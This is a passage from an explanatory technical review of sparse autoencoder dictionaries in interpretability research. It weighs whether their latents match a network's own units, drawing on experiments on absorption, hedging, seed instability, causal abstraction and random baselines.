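| Red circle | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Blue square or blue circle | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Red triangle | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

These networks give the same outputs on the four original objects but treat a red triangle differently. So it matters whether a network uses "red" or "red square", even if neither phrase exactly translates what it represents.

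The translation argument is also hard to reconcile with the commenter's suggestion about later layers. If there were no fact about how the network groups colour and shape, its downstream computation could not reveal one. The commenter may only have meant that human labels are approximations and that researchers can choose whichever they find useful. That is reasonable, but Chughtai and Bushnaq define the network's own units by the simplest causal graph, which doesn't depend on human labels. They treat a simple graph as a sign of how the network is organised, whereas the commenter regards it as a convenience for the researcher.

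Translation may also be harder than labelling latents with familiar words. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises two 2025 papers by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, the second written with Oyvind Tafjord. The first is titled *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, and the second is about neologism learning, which teaches a language model new words for concepts without changing its existing weights. In an early experiment, the ordinary English word "lack" turned out to be what the researchers call a "machine-only synonym". If a word can have a different meaning for a model than for people, a latent's plausible label may be a poor translation. This would weaken the case for a readable dictionary even if its latents captured the right concepts.

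### How much of the quarrel is about definitions

At the end of the second reply, the commenter admitted to having missed that "activation space" meant the activations of one layer only. This misunderstanding explains a good part of the dispute. The commenter's recommended remedies all fall outside Chughtai and Bushnaq's definition, so they support the post's narrow claim that researchers very likely need information from beyond a single layer to decompose a network well.

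Another critic of the title similarly argued that a layer's activations are a very good place to start because they contain all the information the network needs for its prediction, even though looking at one layer isn't enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq could accept this.

The two sides still disagree about goals. The commenter would happily give up knowing a network's exact structure for a correct list of its concepts, while Chughtai and Bushnaq want the parts of the computation and the connections between them. The same disagreement came up when another reader suggested that steering with a latent, or removing it, is more or less enough to tell whether the network uses it. The reply was that such tests give some signal but researchers should be more ambitious.

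For the more modest goal, the commenter's position is reasonable and Bushnaq's objections do not refute it, because a list of concepts can be correct even if it groups them differently than the network does. For the more ambitious goal, Bushnaq's argument is stronger, because the commenter's remedies all involve going back to the network's computation to find the structure.

Bushnaq and the commenter also disagree about how far an ordinary dictionary is from the network's own units. The commenter expects to keep most of the dictionary and rearrange it, while Bushnaq expects to end up with a new one. This is an empirical question, and neither offered measurements.

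### What the reply needs to be true

The commenter's defence depends most on the claim that SAEs find the concepts a network represents, in a form people can understand. The commenter doubted that they do, and thought this was the biggest problem with SAEs, ahead of anything in Chughtai and Bushnaq's post. The blogger agarriga is somewhat more positive, writing in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that many of the things SAEs find are uninterpretable but a good portion are interpretable. That may be enough for exploring a network, but it is far from a complete list of the network's concepts.

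The dictionary also has to be reasonably complete, because a missing feature is worse than a badly grouped one. In an undated entry on the SAEs available at the time, Bushnaq estimated that inserting a leading SAE into a language model usually degraded its predictions to about the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best result he knew of was one tenth, for a dictionary with 16 million latents that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4.

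Published scores can make the damage look smaller than it is. In an example from the discussion of that entry, a model's prediction loss rises from 2 to 3 with an SAE inserted, and to 13 when researchers wipe out the activations. The SAE has then recovered 10 of the 11 points, or about 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability. The errors could be small inaccuracies spread over many latents rather than whole missing concepts, but a researcher can't assume that the dictionary contains everything the network uses and that only the grouping is wrong. Another participant accepted that the damage was real but guessed that SAEs could still be useful, and preferred to judge them by how well they help with practical tasks.

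Regrouping also has to be feasible, which it would be if each of the network's own units combined only a few latents and attribution or a transcoder reliably showed which ones. With 10,000 latents, pairs alone give about 50 million possible combinations, so a researcher would need good evidence from the later layers to know which to check. If most units combined hundreds of latents, finding the units would be much like starting from the neurons.

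The commenter also raised the risk that an SAE might learn so many fragments of functions like the squaring example that they would overwhelm anyone analysing them. The commenter tentatively thought the empirical results did not suggest this, but cited none.

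## The case that several breakdowns can be valid at once

The third view of the mismatch holds that several divisions of the same activations can each be accurate, and that the task determines which one a researcher should use. It drops the assumption that a network has one correct set of units, which anyone who says that a dictionary misses the network's own units is making. This goes further than the argument about translation, which concerned how well human labels fit a network's concepts.

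Much of the evidence comes from Leask and colleagues, who call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no variants), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its units splits into smaller ones). They tested whether a large enough dictionary would reach the true features that Bricken and colleagues had conjectured. They used one technique to test completeness and another to test atomicity.

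### What small dictionaries leave out

When a larger dictionary has more latents on some topic than a smaller one, the extra latents might be narrower versions of the smaller dictionary's latents, or they might contain new information. SAE stitching is a way to tell the difference. A researcher adds the contribution of one latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measures how the error changes. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing and the reconstruction now counts it twice, so they call the added latent a reconstruction latent.

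Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is 0.7 or less. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, reports the results of adding each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one, one at a time.

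| Type of latent | Number | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", and the similarity between the two is only 0.35.

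The division into two types is rough. Almost a third of the supposedly redundant latents also reduced the error, and Bussmann and Leask admit that the threshold of 0.7 was somewhat arbitrary. For two dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that worked was 0.4. But the main finding doesn't depend on the threshold, because hundreds of latents improved the smaller dictionary however they are classified.

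This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but that does little to undermine the idea of a single correct dictionary, which might just be large. A more serious problem for that idea is that larger dictionaries also change the latents they share with smaller ones.

### What large dictionaries are made of

Some reconstruction latents were each similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary. This is the reverse of feature splitting, and suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have latents only for the six separate properties, while a larger one has room for all nine combinations, which are sparser. The same layer could therefore yield separate properties at one dictionary size and their combinations at another.

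To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which breaks another SAE's latents into smaller parts. They trained it on the first SAE's 49,152 decoder directions, which it rebuilds from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents. On average, four meta-latents were active for each latent.

One latent in the large dictionary represents Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE decomposed it into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included ones for sports activities, references to Ireland, and words starting with R.

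To test whether the decompositions made sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for a given latent and had it pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so many latents in the large dictionary look like combinations of latents from a small one.

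However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for "Einstein". Even if the Einstein direction were exactly a sum of other directions, a later layer might still read it as a unit, just as some circuits in Bushnaq's hypothetical model look up facts about elephants while others read an animal's size. The experiment shows that the latents of a large dictionary often aren't atomic, but it doesn't test which directions the later layers use.

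Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers who want canonical units look for them with other methods. For those who want a useful tool, they suggest trying several dictionary sizes and picking the one that suits the task. Their tests support trying several sizes. When they used a single latent to predict a known property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied across datasets. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

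### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Uniqueness is easier to test, because a researcher can train the same SAE twice. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026, first released as a preprint in January 2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed, keeping even the order of the training data the same.

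Two dictionaries can contain the same latents in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder directions and the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched the same two latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

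Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly accurately which texts would activate it. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that dictionary might never find the first latent.

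The amount of overlap depends on the type of SAE. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Their dictionaries were smaller and their test was looser, but their SAEs also penalized the latents' total strength, and Paulo and Belrose agree that such SAEs are more stable than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a universal list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports that SAEs can behave similarly without reliably learning the same features.

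### When a coarse description is accurate

Showing that two different dictionaries can both be right requires a standard of accuracy that more than one description can meet. Causal abstraction provides one. It is a formal relation under which a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, in this case the network. The basic requirement is that changing a variable in the simple model has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

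Suppose a network reads four letters and has to say whether two comparisons agree. It should answer yes if the first pair of letters match and the second pair match, or if neither pair does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained a small network on a version of this task with lists of numbers in place of letters. They compared it with several causal models, including these two:

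- The fine model works out whether the left pair match, works out whether the right pair match, and then compares the two results.
- The coarse model works out whether the left pair match, and then gets from there to the answer in a single step, using the last two letters.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run to another. It works as follows for the variable "left pair match".

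1. Choose the part of the network that might hold this variable, such as a group of neurons or a direction in activation space.
2. Run the network on AABC. The left pair match and the right pair don't, so the answer is no.
3. Run it on ABCC, where the left pair don't match, and record the state of the chosen part.
4. Run it on AABC again, but replace the state of the chosen part with the recorded one.
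5. Compare the network's answer with the causal model's. Both models predict yes, because now neither pair matches.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network agrees with the causal model. The fine model also predicts what will happen if they copy the result for the right pair, which the coarse model has no variable for. A network that passes every test of the fine model will therefore pass every test of the coarse one. Both models are accurate, but the coarse one includes less detail.

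Not every simplification is accurate, though. The next table shows two ways to replace the fine model's two variables with a single one.

| Left pair | Right pair | Answer | Number of matching pairs | At least one pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | yes | 2 | true |
| match | differ | no | 1 | true |
| differ | match | no | 1 | true |
| differ | differ | yes | 0 | false |

"Number of matching pairs" can group the two middle rows because both lead to the same answer, so setting the variable to 1 has a definite effect. "At least one pair matches" groups the first three rows, which lead to different answers. Setting it to true therefore has no definite effect, and no causal model of the network can use it on its own to produce the answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a mapping consistent if running the network and then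 translating its state into the simple model gives the same result as translating first and then running the simple model. Of the two variables, only the number of matching pairs meets this condition.

A description can also be convenient but inaccurate. If the left pair match in every example a researcher has, the rule "say yes if the right pair match" will predict every answer, but it will fail once someone changes the left pair so that they no longer match. Interventions that only copy states from the researcher's examples wouldn't expose this problem, so the strength of a causal abstraction claim depends on the range of interventions used to test it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) similarly ties the claim that a system implements a computation to which interventions count as evidence.

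The same standard applies to latents. In discussing their stitching experiments, Bussmann and Leask mention that the 768-latent dictionary has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-latent dictionary has latents for individual days. The weekday direction seems to be close to the average of the directions for individual days. If a later layer only predicts that a time of day will follow, it may treat all the days alike, in which case "weekday" is a legitimate variable for that part of the computation. But "weekday" is too coarse for a layer that works out which day comes after Tuesday, so the weekday latent and the individual-day latents can each be correct for a different part of the network.

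This gives the third view a precise and demanding form. A researcher can choose the level of detail, but whether a description is accurate at that level depends on the network. Neither training an SAE nor finding a dictionary useful for some task establishes that the description is accurate.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Coarse and fine descriptions of the same process don't conflict. Méloux and colleagues looked for incompatible explanations. They fixed the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, and counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

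Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could search it more or less exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron whose activations are 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs could be an OR gate, if anything above 0 counts as true, or an AND gate, if only 2 does. They kept an interpretation only if it was consistent with the interpretations of earlier neurons. This left an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

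They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to test for each in the network. Both algorithms passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions did not reduce it further. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

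These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might be different. But their result is awkward for Chughtai and Bushnaq, who would define the network's own units by the simplest causal graph, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that a single extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation.

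When several explanations pass the same tests, one possible response is to accept them all as valid, as long as they can be used to predict and control the network's behaviour. Another is to make the tests stricter, for instance by requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out.

Sutter and colleagues give another reason for stricter tests. An interchange intervention requires a map that identifies which part of the activations holds each variable. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amount to choosing a new set of perpendicular axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. They proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a valid abstraction of any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that every layer keeps all the information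 about the input and can produce every output.

Roughly, this is possible because each input puts the network in a different state, so a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It can assign each state whatever value the algorithm needs, and after an intervention it can select a state that leads to the right output. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

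Their experiments show that this happens in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. An algorithm for this task passed 100% of the interventions on untrained models with random weights when the map was flexible. With a linear map, it passed nearly all of them only once the model was fully trained, and its score during training roughly followed the model's ability.

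The flexible maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names outside the training data, so testing on new inputs catches at least some of these false matches. Another safeguard is to use linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, but this relies on an assumption about the network. Sutter and colleagues could not find a principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

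SAE latents are directions, so a researcher who tests them one at a time is already using a simple map. This gives some protection against the lookup-table problem. It doesn't help with the XOR result, where Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to neurons and still found many answers.

### Coarse and fine latents in one dictionary

If several levels of detail can be accurate, a researcher might prefer a dictionary that includes all of them. Training a larger SAE doesn't achieve this, because narrow latents tend to replace general ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) propose training several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones.

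Let *M* be the set of dictionary sizes, and let **x̂**ₘ be the reconstruction that uses only the first *m* latents. Leaving out a minor extra term, the loss is the sum of the errors at every size:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

A separate rule limits how many latents are active. The first few thousand latents have to reconstruct every activation reasonably well on their own, so they have to be general, while later latents can specialise.

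For example, suppose the name "Lily" produces an activation made up of a direction for female words and a perpendicular direction for Lily, each with strength 1. A large ordinary SAE can use one active latent instead of two by giving "Lily" its own latent, which covers both directions, and switching off the general latent for female words. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary may have no latent for Lily. That dictionary's squared error is 2 with the general latent off and 1 with it on, so the general latent stays on.

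Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048. They compared it with a standard SAE that also averaged 40 active latents.

| Measure | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which narrow latents displace a general one | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to detect a word's first letter | 1 | 3 |
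| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

It also isolated individual concepts better. As the dictionary grew, it improved or stayed the same on most measures, while other designs often got worse. Training took about 50% longer.

These are good results for a small change to the loss, and they make the choice of dictionary size less important. But the new loss still depends only on one layer's activations. It favours a hierarchy of general and specific latents because its designers expect concepts to have that structure. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's terms, a Matryoshka SAE is a better guess about the form of the decomposition, but it could still divide a curve in the wrong places.

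### Is there no right answer, or only a poor method?

Bussmann and colleagues interpret their results differently, arguing that the problems with large SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" that simple changes can overcome. If so, dictionaries may vary with size and seed because of how SAEs are trained, and the network could still have a single correct breakdown.

The seed study fits this explanation quite well. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's loss, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves), so training can end at a different one each time. Overlap also rose when they trained for longer, as one would expect if some of the disagreement came from unfinished training.

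More recent work suggests that the disagreement is also less serious than it appears from the 30% figure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

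Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents tend to lie in regions of activation space that do reappear across seeds. For instance, two dictionaries might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. This gives some support to both sides. The plane is reproducible, but if nothing favours one pair of axes over another, there may be no correct latents within it.

Stability alone wouldn't be enough to identify the network's own units, because training with every seed might produce the same latents for a curve that the network doesn't use. It would be stronger evidence if a method that uses the network's computation, such as parameter decomposition, produced the same number of components however many the researcher allowed.

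Toy examples show that dictionaries can disagree even when a correct one exists, so disagreement alone does not show that there is no correct dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues generated data from 20 known features arranged in a tree, where each feature could appear only when its parent did. An ordinary SAE with 20 latents got the features wrong, because the latent for a parent switched off whenever one of its children was present. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered them almost exactly. Elhage and colleagues also chose the five features that their tiny networks had to store, so a dictionary could be checked against a known list.

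The XOR result is harder to explain away than the variation between SAEs. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible circuits, so the variety they found can't be the result of a training run that stopped at a poor solution. Someone who believes in a single correct answer has to say that their tests were too permissive, and then provide a stricter test that only one explanation passes. Méloux and colleagues suggest where such a test might come from, but they don't have one. Until someone does, the XOR result is a real reason to doubt that a network's own units are always unique, though the variation between SAEs is only weak evidence against a network having such units.

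## Do dictionaries find the right concepts at all?

The commenter who defended dictionaries assumed that an SAE finds the concepts a network represents and only groups them differently. That assumption would be wrong if latents often left out part of a concept or mixed in parts of others. It is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of the model's true features, so several researchers have used artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

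### Four features in two dimensions

Evan Anders and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024). Like the coloured shapes, each input combined one of two *x* features with one of two *y* features. A tiny network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing the *x* features as opposite directions along one axis and the *y* features as opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations.

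The latents tended to point along the diagonals, so each one represented a pair of features, such as the second *x* feature and the first *y* feature. This happened whether the two features in an input always had the same strength or varied in strength independently. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty didn't reliably prevent it, and neither did penalising latents for being similar. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs found the true features more often, but still not consistently.

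Readers doubted that the SAEs had made a mistake. When the strengths are equal, every activation lies exactly on a diagonal, so the pairs are the natural features of the data, as Anders conceded. When the strengths *a* and *b* vary independently between 0 and 1, the diagonals still give a lower sparsity penalty. Latents along the axes have strengths *a* and *b*, which add up to 1 on average. The two nearest diagonal latents reconstruct the same activation exactly with a total strength of

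$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b)$$

which averages about 0.94. Another reader argued that the activations contained no information about which axes Anders and colleagues had started from, and counted the result as a success for the SAE. The experiment supports Chughtai and Bushnaq's claim that SAEs can learn combinations, but it also fits the commenter's claim that the combinations contain the right information.

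### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

For the synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each with a random direction. About 20 features were active at a time, independently of each other, so there were no regular combinations for a latent to capture. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

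In the simpler version, every feature was active equally often. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, even though their reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features. The other autoencoders had learned different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

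In the more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, the 8% would account for a little over half of all the times a feature was active, and TopK's 43% would account for almost 99%. So these dictionaries cover much more of a typical activation than the percentages suggest, but they miss most of the rare concepts.

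Real features are also correlated, which this test leaves out. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated it on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic dataset with more structured correlations. With 20 latents active, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other types. They suspect that TopK's advantage is specific to artificial data, because it didn't carry over to their tests on language models.

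### General latents with hidden exceptions

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified a more specific fault, which occurs when one feature implies another. Its toy data had four features with perpendicular directions, and an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly when the features were independent. Chanin and colleagues then changed the data so that feature 1 appeared only when feature 0 was also present. The latent for feature 0 now switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 had a direction that combined both features.

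They call this absorption. It happened in the "Lily" example, where the latent for "Lily" displaced the general latent for female words because that left one latent active instead of two.

Absorption also happens in real models. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, but it is off for the word "short", which has its own latent. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent affected the answer far more than ablating any other latent. They then removed the part of that latent's direction that pointed along "starts with S", and ablating what remained no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" latent had carried the first-letter information in place of the general one.

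Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and their results suggest that changing an SAE's size or sparsity isn't enough to remove it. Absorption is also easy to overlook, because a researcher who looks only at texts that activate a latent won't see the ones where it fails to activate. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a latent that is active on 95% of words beginning with S but off on an arbitrary 5%.

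Researchers have since tried to measure and reduce absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to other families of concepts. It counts absorption as full only when all the main latents for a letter are off and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along that letter's direction. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption considerably.

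### Latents that mix in other concepts

Matryoshka SAEs are more prone to another fault, however. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied dictionaries with too few latents for the features in the data. Ideally, each latent would represent one feature and ignore the features that have no latent. But if the features are correlated, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing in some of a missing feature.

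For example, suppose a dictionary has a single latent, and the activations contain two perpendicular features, "city" and "capital", each with strength 1 when present. As in one of the paper's toy models, 30% of activations contain only "city" and 10% contain both. A latent pointing along "city" misses "capital", so its average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards "capital" lowers the error to 0.07.

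| Activation | True amounts of "city" and "capital" | Reconstructed amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary city | 1 and 0 | 0.92 and 0.28 |
| Capital city | 1 and 1 | 1.19 and 0.36 |

The tilted latent has a lower error, but it adds some of the "capital" feature to the reconstruction of every ordinary city. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

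Chanin and colleagues call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. A stronger penalty would not help in this example, because the latent is active on the same inputs with or without the tilt. A strong enough penalty did prevent hedging when the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. Any old latents that had been hedging should then lose the parts that belonged to the new ones. Measured hedging fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero.

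A larger dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka training tends to reduce absorption but increases hedging, because its inner dictionaries are small. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting how much each inner dictionary counts towards the loss gives a better balance, though both faults remain.

### The wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can be large enough and still go wrong if its L0 is too low. Suppose the activation for "Canada" is the sum of four perpendicular features of strength 1, for country, North America, noun, and words starting with C, but the SAE can use only three latents. A correct dictionary must leave one feature out, which gives a squared error of 1. But if the latents for the other three features each contain a third of the "noun" direction, they can reconstruct the activation exactly. This mixing lowers the average error as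 long as the other three features usually occur in nouns.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, produced this effect with five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that dictionary. Four of its latents each took on part of the remaining feature, which tended to be active alongside theirs. If that feature instead tended to be absent when theirs were active, the four latents took on a negative amount of it. In a language model, this could put a negative amount of "Harry Potter" into a latent for French poetry.

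A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and at a low L0 this would rank the correct dictionary below the wrong one. An L0 of 18, which is too high, was also harmful but left many latents correct, while an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

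A good latent should have little to do with most activations, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this to estimate the right L0 for a real model. They trained SAEs at different L0s and measured how strongly the activations overlapped with latents that should have been irrelevant. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs were also best at detecting known concepts at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may contain a good deal of this mixing. But there may not be one correct L0, because at 750 some of the Gemma latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

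### Concepts that a design cannot isolate

Some errors depend on the type of SAE. Hindupur and colleagues describe a duality between an SAE's design and the geometry of the concepts it can find.

This follows partly from the form of the encoder. A ReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose low, medium and high temperatures produce activations of 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction. One latent can be active only for low temperatures and another only for high ones, but none can be active only for medium ones. A later layer could still single out medium temperatures with two neurons, since ReLU(*x* − 1) − 2 × ReLU(*x* − 2) is 1 for medium and 0 for the other two.

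A TopK autoencoder can give medium temperatures their own latent, because a latent is active only if its value is among the largest. But it uses the same number of latents for every input, however many concepts the input contains. Ordinary latents also can't be negative, so a concept that runs in two opposite directions needs two latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes a design for such concepts. Each design therefore makes some concepts easier to represent than others, and a researcher who doesn't know the geometry of a model's concepts can't tell in advance which ones the dictionary will miss.

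### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they judge dictionaries by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures by leaving parts of an SAE random. If a measure reflects how well an SAE has learned a model's features, fully trained SAEs should score much higher on it than partly random ones.

They created three baselines. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the decoder and the thresholds for activating latents learn. A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

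| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 at detecting a concept. In the editing test, Korznikov and colleagues changed some of the latents for "Paris" to the values they had for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

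They also measured automated interpretability. In this test, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88, almost as high as the fully trained one's 0.90.

High scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. But Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat overstated. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across Gemma and Llama. They were also significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of the comparisons and at editing facts in 20.

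The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 to the feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Its encoder can also learn to detect the feature precisely. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity to the feature of only about 0.31, and the scores fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64 for detection and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing. These results and those for the fully frozen decoder are better evidence against the measures than the results at 0.8.

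Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that developers of new SAE designs report the same baselines, since beating those baselines by a wide margin would be stronger evidence of real learning.

Average scores can also hide problems with the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation strength were less interpretable and more redundant. An average that counts every latent equally gives these few latents almost no weight. Yet in the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation strength on an input.

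### Dictionaries for untrained networks

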